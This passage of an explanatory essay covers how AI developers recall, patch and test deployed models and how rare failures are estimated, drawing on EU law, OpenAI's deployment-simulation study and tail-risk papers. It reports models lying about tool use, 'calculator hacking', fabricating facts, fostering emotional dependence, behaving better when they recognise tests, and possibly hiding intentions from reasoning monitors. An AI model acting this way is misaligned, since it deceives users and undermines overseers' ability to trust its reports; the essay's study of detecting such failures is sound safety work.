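If the provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring model, has reason to think the system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system at once, as appropriate. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a breach can order correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system. For general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply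 with its duties, reduce a serious EU-wide risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that ignores such a request.

Neither power has much of a record yet. The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, and the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Orders made under older law give a better idea of what these powers can achieve. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its open weights could still be downloaded. Similarly, a recall order can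 bind a developer and the companies that host the model, but it can't retrieve copies from unknown computers.

### Speed and the size of mistakes

A developer that can correct every copy at once can also damage every copy at once. Suppose one update in 20 is bad. If a single operator runs all the copies, each update has a 5% chance of spoiling all of them. If ten independent operators each run a tenth of the copies and prepare their own updates, there is a 40% chance that at least one update is bad, but only about a 9% chance that more than one is. The average damage is the same, but with ten operators each bad update affects only a tenth of the copies, and customers of the operator that made the mistake can switch to another.

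A single operator has the advantage when a flaw needs repair. If the single operator installs a fix in five days and the ten operators take 30 days on average, a flaw shared by all ten does six times as much harm after its discovery as it would under the single operator. Pinning a model version involves the same trade-off. A business using a date-stamped version of GPT-4o in April 2025 did not receive that month's update, which made the model flatter users, but it would also have missed a good update.

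Developers can let customers stay on an old version through ordinary updates and override that choice when a flaw is dangerous. OpenAI's safety exception gives it that right, but someone at the company still has to decide that the danger outweighs the protests.

Spreading control among many operators limits new mistakes only if the operators make them separately. When hundreds of companies run the same open-weight model, they all inherit the flaws it had when it was released. Their customers encounter the same errors, as they would with a central service, but no one can correct every copy.

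## Finding flaws too rare to be reported

A developer can fix a flaw in every copy of a model only if someone knows the flaw exists. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose in one answer in ten million, and the few people who take it believe their illness got worse. The developer could update every copy overnight, but it has no failed answer to train on, no test for the next version and no reason to start work. In the earlier example of a flaw that occurred once a day, it took about 55 years for the developer to learn of the flaw from complaints. The developer has to search for such flaws deliberately, and what it can find depends largely on how many answers it can check.

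### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each decision, and testers see no failures in n decisions. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could plausibly be, testers conventionally use the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

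After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that makes a billion decisions a day could fail three million times a day. To rule out a rate of one in ten million, testers need about 30 million clean trials. If they see one failure, they need about 47 million trials in total.

A model that makes a billion decisions a day can work through 30 million test cases in 43 minutes, and many copies can take the test at once. This is an advantage of identical copies, since nobody could put 30 million cases to a hiring manager. Judging the answers is harder. A person reading one answer a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 250 years, so a second model has to do most of the grading. If that grader detects only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

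The rule also requires independent trials. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave several models the same safety prompts repeatedly and treated each answer as an independent trial. Repetition could reveal substantially different failure rates in models that scored about the same when they answered each prompt only a few times. But Broadwater warns that answers may be correlated, for example because of server conditions, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

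Suppose testers run 300,000 prompts 100 times each, for 30 million trials, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula used earlier for correlated forecasters, each set of 100 answers is worth about two independent ones. The whole test is worth roughly 600,000 independent trials instead of 30 million, so it rules out only rates above one in 200,000.

Finally, the test cases must represent what users will ask. Thirty million answers without a flaw to questions in English are weak evidence about how the model will handle questions in Welsh, next year's questions, or people who keep rewording a request until the model complies.

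### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Most safety tests are deliberately unrepresentative, because testers pick difficult or dangerous questions. These tests can show that a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it will. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method that OpenAI now uses to estimate that frequency before release.

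Engineers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Other software, built on GPT-5, counts the kinds already listed to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same software counts them in real use to check the forecast.

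OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tracked 20 behaviours across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the behaviours were types of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The median forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Errors at the extreme could be roughly ten times larger.

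Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were. All figures are failures per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
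| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that encouragement of emotional dependence would fall slightly, but it rose 2.5-fold. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

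Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was more useful for large changes, which a developer most needs to know about when deciding whether to release a model. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Across three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of such large changes in harmful content 12 times out of 13, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

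The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved their software and revised the forecasts before looking at the results. This makes the test fairly convincing, although every step took place inside OpenAI. To find the source of the errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated service and the real one. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI expects errors from an imperfect simulation to be easier to reduce than errors caused by changes in what users ask.

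Real conversations also have the advantage of looking less like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would hide the flaws the testers want to find. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, but it identified conventional tests almost every time.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on outside systems. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of files, programs and websites. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A model asked to pick out the real session was right 88% of the time, but it did no better than chance once the imitating model was given the original record and a copy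 of the code.

### What lies below the floor

Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations during the period. It appeared with GPT-5.1, before OpenAI used the method in this way. A later reconstruction showed that the audit would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

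OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a flaw just below that rate could cause nearly 5,000 failures a day.

Misbehaviour of a kind that nobody has listed must be more common than a listed kind to be detected. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit always detects a new kind once it has appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's actual use, the audit should then reveal any new kind more common than about one in 35,000. They found no new kinds. At a billion answers a day, though, a flaw at that rate would cause about 28,600 failures a day.

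The table applies the same arithmetic to other rates.

| Failure rate | Failures a day at a billion decisions | Chance of at least one in a million samples | Clean trials needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 600,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in ten million | 100 | About 10% | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.1% | 3 billion |

Even if a one-in-ten-million failure does appear in the sample, it will probably appear only once. Auditors may overlook a single odd answer, and the developer could not confidently estimate a failure rate from it. Running more conversations makes it possible to detect rarer failures, but detecting failures one-tenth as common takes ten times as many answers.

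More samples would not cover the conversations that OpenAI left out. The main study excluded conversations with attached files and those of business customers, programmers using the API and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The simulation also produced only one new answer per conversation. Early experiments with several answers did not improve the forecasts much, but a model could slowly make someone dependent on it without any single answer looking alarming.

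Outsiders can run a rougher version of the same test. The researchers repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 with the users' consent. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. A regulator could use this version to spot a large deterioration without seeing anyone's private messages, but it would miss most rare flaws.

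### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

A developer can also estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for one. Engineers similarly estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that query. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply the next time. A tester who asks once will almost always see a refusal and record a pass, but measuring the probability shows that this query is riskier than one the model would refuse ten million times in a row.

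The next step is to rank the test queries by this probability and look at the worst ones. The worst query in a larger set will usually be worse, and Jones and colleagues found that its probability rises in a regular pattern as the set grows. As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically succeeds once in 10^6 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has an exponent of 2.67 and succeeds about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

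The paper gives each query a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises, for the highest scores. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use. They can then forecast the worst single query, the share of queries above some danger level, or the chance that at least one answer goes wrong.

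They tested this mainly on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically written queries for each. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin, since the truth could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000. But without a forecast, a developer that has seen no failures in 900 queries has only the rule of three, which allows any rate up to one in 300.

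The forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer. The forecast also uses only ten scores, so one unusual query can tilt the line and change the result.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. They tested what happens when there are more queries, but not what happens when the queries change. People trying to misuse a model change their queries by copying whatever worked for someone else. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion has to cover a million times as many. The researchers think the method would work at that scale, but checking it directly would be too expensive.

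### Making rare answers common

Measuring an elicitation probability by asking the same question repeatedly is slow when the answer is rare. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues found a quicker way to measure the probability of any harmful answer.

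Researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity while it writes, and collect answers from that version. They then count each harmful answer as a fraction of a failure, based on how much less likely the original model was to write it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives the same answer half the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Each is 5,000 times less likely in the original, so together they count as 0.05 of a failure in 500 attempts, or one in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would have produced no harmful answer 95% of the time.

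The researchers tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally matched the results of making each request 10,000 times, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but it complied with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Angell and colleagues also showed that one wording of a question may not be representative of others. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A developer who tested only the first wording would think the flaw was extremely rare, when it was common with a slightly different wording.

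The check against 10,000 attempts cannot confirm the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion. The method also needs access to the weights, so an outside auditor could not use it on a closed model without the developer's help. It relies on a grader to recognise harm, which the researchers list as a limitation.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, checked estimates of much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each was the probability that a random input would make a model choose one particular next word. They could check the estimates because they used tiny models, with one to four layers, whose outputs for 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs earlier researchers had already recorded.

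The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of nine successive thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the method discards the cases that fell short and makes varied copies of the rest, which makes it possible to reach the rare event without waiting for it to happen by chance. The method works on the model's internal activity because that can change gradually, whereas text can only change a word at a time.

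No method performed best in every comparison. Some older ones searched for inputs that would trigger the word, often found none, and returned an estimate of zero. Another tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from word to word. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Someone checking for a catastrophe may prefer a method that overestimates, because an estimate of zero could end the search too early.

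*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from physics to find unusually hard-to-read stories written by a small model trained on children's stories. A program cuts off a finished story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The program tends to keep endings that make the text harder to read and reject others, then corrects the statistics for that preference. Using about 400 million tokens, it found stories orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling did with the same number.

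Nobody had the true rates for the rarest stories, so the researchers compared separate runs and checked how the estimates changed when they doubled the length of each run. Some changed substantially, but they were probably not wrong by a factor of ten. The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders could use it on commercial models. Many of the hardest stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, and a filter that uses little compute can check for repetition before a story is finished.

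Reading difficulty changes by degrees, so the program can measure whether its search is getting closer to a failure. Many moral failures don't develop gradually. An answer may be harmless until one wrong number makes it deadly, which leaves no intermediate steps to guide the search. Together these papers make it much easier to measure a rare failure that somebody has already defined, but they do less to reveal one that nobody has thought of.

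### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, studied failure records from nine large IBM products. He sorted the faults by how long one installation would run, on average, before each one caused trouble. For about a third of the faults, the rarest class, that average was around 5,000 years. Only about 2% caused trouble more often than once in 50 years. IBM knew about the rare faults because its customers' machines had run for a combined total of thousands of years.

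Adams advised against installing fixes for most faults that a customer had not yet encountered. Installing a fix for a 5,000-year fault took time and could introduce a new fault, while the original fault would almost certainly never occur on that customer's machine. He thought preventive fixes were worthwhile mainly for the few faults that troubled many customers.

Adams's advice made sense for one customer with one installation, but the calculation is different for a developer that runs every copy. A copy that makes a decision every ten seconds makes about 3.2 million a year, so a one-in-a-billion flaw would appear in that copy about once in 317 years. About 116,000 such copies would together make a billion decisions a day, so the flaw would appear among them about once a day. The developer also has to apply a fix only once, while IBM's customers each had to install it. Many of the failures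 Adams studied were interruptions, whereas a rare flaw in a model that gives medical advice can kill someone.

His caution about new faults still applies. An update that removes a flaw causing 100 failures a day might introduce one that occurs once in 250,000 answers, which would cause 4,000 failures a day and be too rare for Deployment Simulation to measure. A filter for the one dangerous case may therefore be safer than changing the weights.

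### Rare failures that look like ordinary answers

Every method so far depends on recognising a failure when it appears. That is easy if an agent deletes a customer's database or a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison. One example is enough to start an investigation, and engineers can build a grader from it to search for more.

Other failures look like ordinary answers. A screening model ranks an applicant 40th, and nobody reading the ranking can see that the model would have ranked her 30th if she had not mentioned a disability. A medical answer may recommend the standard treatment to someone with a rare condition that makes it dangerous. The grader passes these answers, so more sampling does not help. The rule of three gives no upper bound on the failure rate if the grader recognises none of the failures, even after it has checked millions of answers.

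The OpenAI graders described by Williams and colleagues count an answer as containing fabricated facts if the model presents something as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it is not. This catches a model that knowingly makes things up, but not one that is sincerely wrong. The researchers warn that this kind of detection will work less well if future models' reasoning is harder to read or if they learn to hide their intentions.

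To find a disguised failure, testers usually have to compare answers. They can give the screening model thousands of pairs of résumés that differ only in the mention of a disability, as the hiring experiments did with employers. Suppose the model rejects 70% of applicants without the disability and 70.5% of otherwise equal applicants with it. With separate random groups, testers would need about 67,000 applications in each group for the difference to be twice what chance typically produces. Matched pairs can reduce that number considerably.

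If only one real applicant in 10,000 has the disability, the developer would have to wait for 670 million applications to collect 67,000 from that group. A tester can write the résumés in an afternoon with the help of another model. Deliberate tests are therefore far better than random samples at finding unfairness to a small group. As with the health-care score, they take little computing, but somebody has to think of checking that group first.

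### What a developer can see in a billion decisions

Heavy use makes rare failures happen more often, but it also gives a developer that monitors all its traffic more chances to notice them. At a million decisions a day, a flaw that affects one decision in ten million appears about every ten days, and each case looks isolated. At a billion decisions a day, it appears about 100 times a day, and a common cause is much easier to see.

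Most of the work is separating those 100 cases from everything else. Suppose a quick monitor catches half of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other answers. Each day it flags 50 real cases and 10,000 false ones. A slower, more careful model can recheck all 10,050. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, that leaves 45 real cases and 100 false ones, which a few people can read in a day.

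In the earlier model of detection, this raises the chance that a failure leads to a recognised report from 0.1% to 45%. A developer that waits for 20 recognised cases would then act after about 44 failures, which would take less than half a day. If it relied on users' complaints, it would act after 20,000 failures and 200 days. Higher volume without the monitor would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of failures before the developer acts.

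In about 44 days, the same monitor would pass on 20 real cases of the one-in-a-billion flaw, along with some 4,400 false ones. Reviewers would then have to notice that the 20 had something in common. They might if all 20 involved the same drug, but probably not if the only link was that each user had mentioned being pregnant several messages earlier.

Monitoring can also give early warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries as they come in. If the worst query had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer last week and a 1 in 1,000 chance this week, the developer can act before the first dangerous answer appears. Using live queries also makes the forecast less vulnerable to changes in what people ask.

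Once engineers know what a flaw looks like, they can search months of stored conversations for it, measure how common it was, find the people it harmed and test a fix on the real cases. By contrast, a hospital that discovers a doctor's mistaken belief rarely has a complete record of the conversations that belief affected.

All this requires the developer to see and keep the traffic. Privacy rules limit how much staff can read, and some business customers require the developer to delete their data. When hundreds of companies run the same open-weight model, no one sees all its answers. A flaw that appears 100 times a day across those companies may appear once a week or less at each, and each company may assume it was chance.
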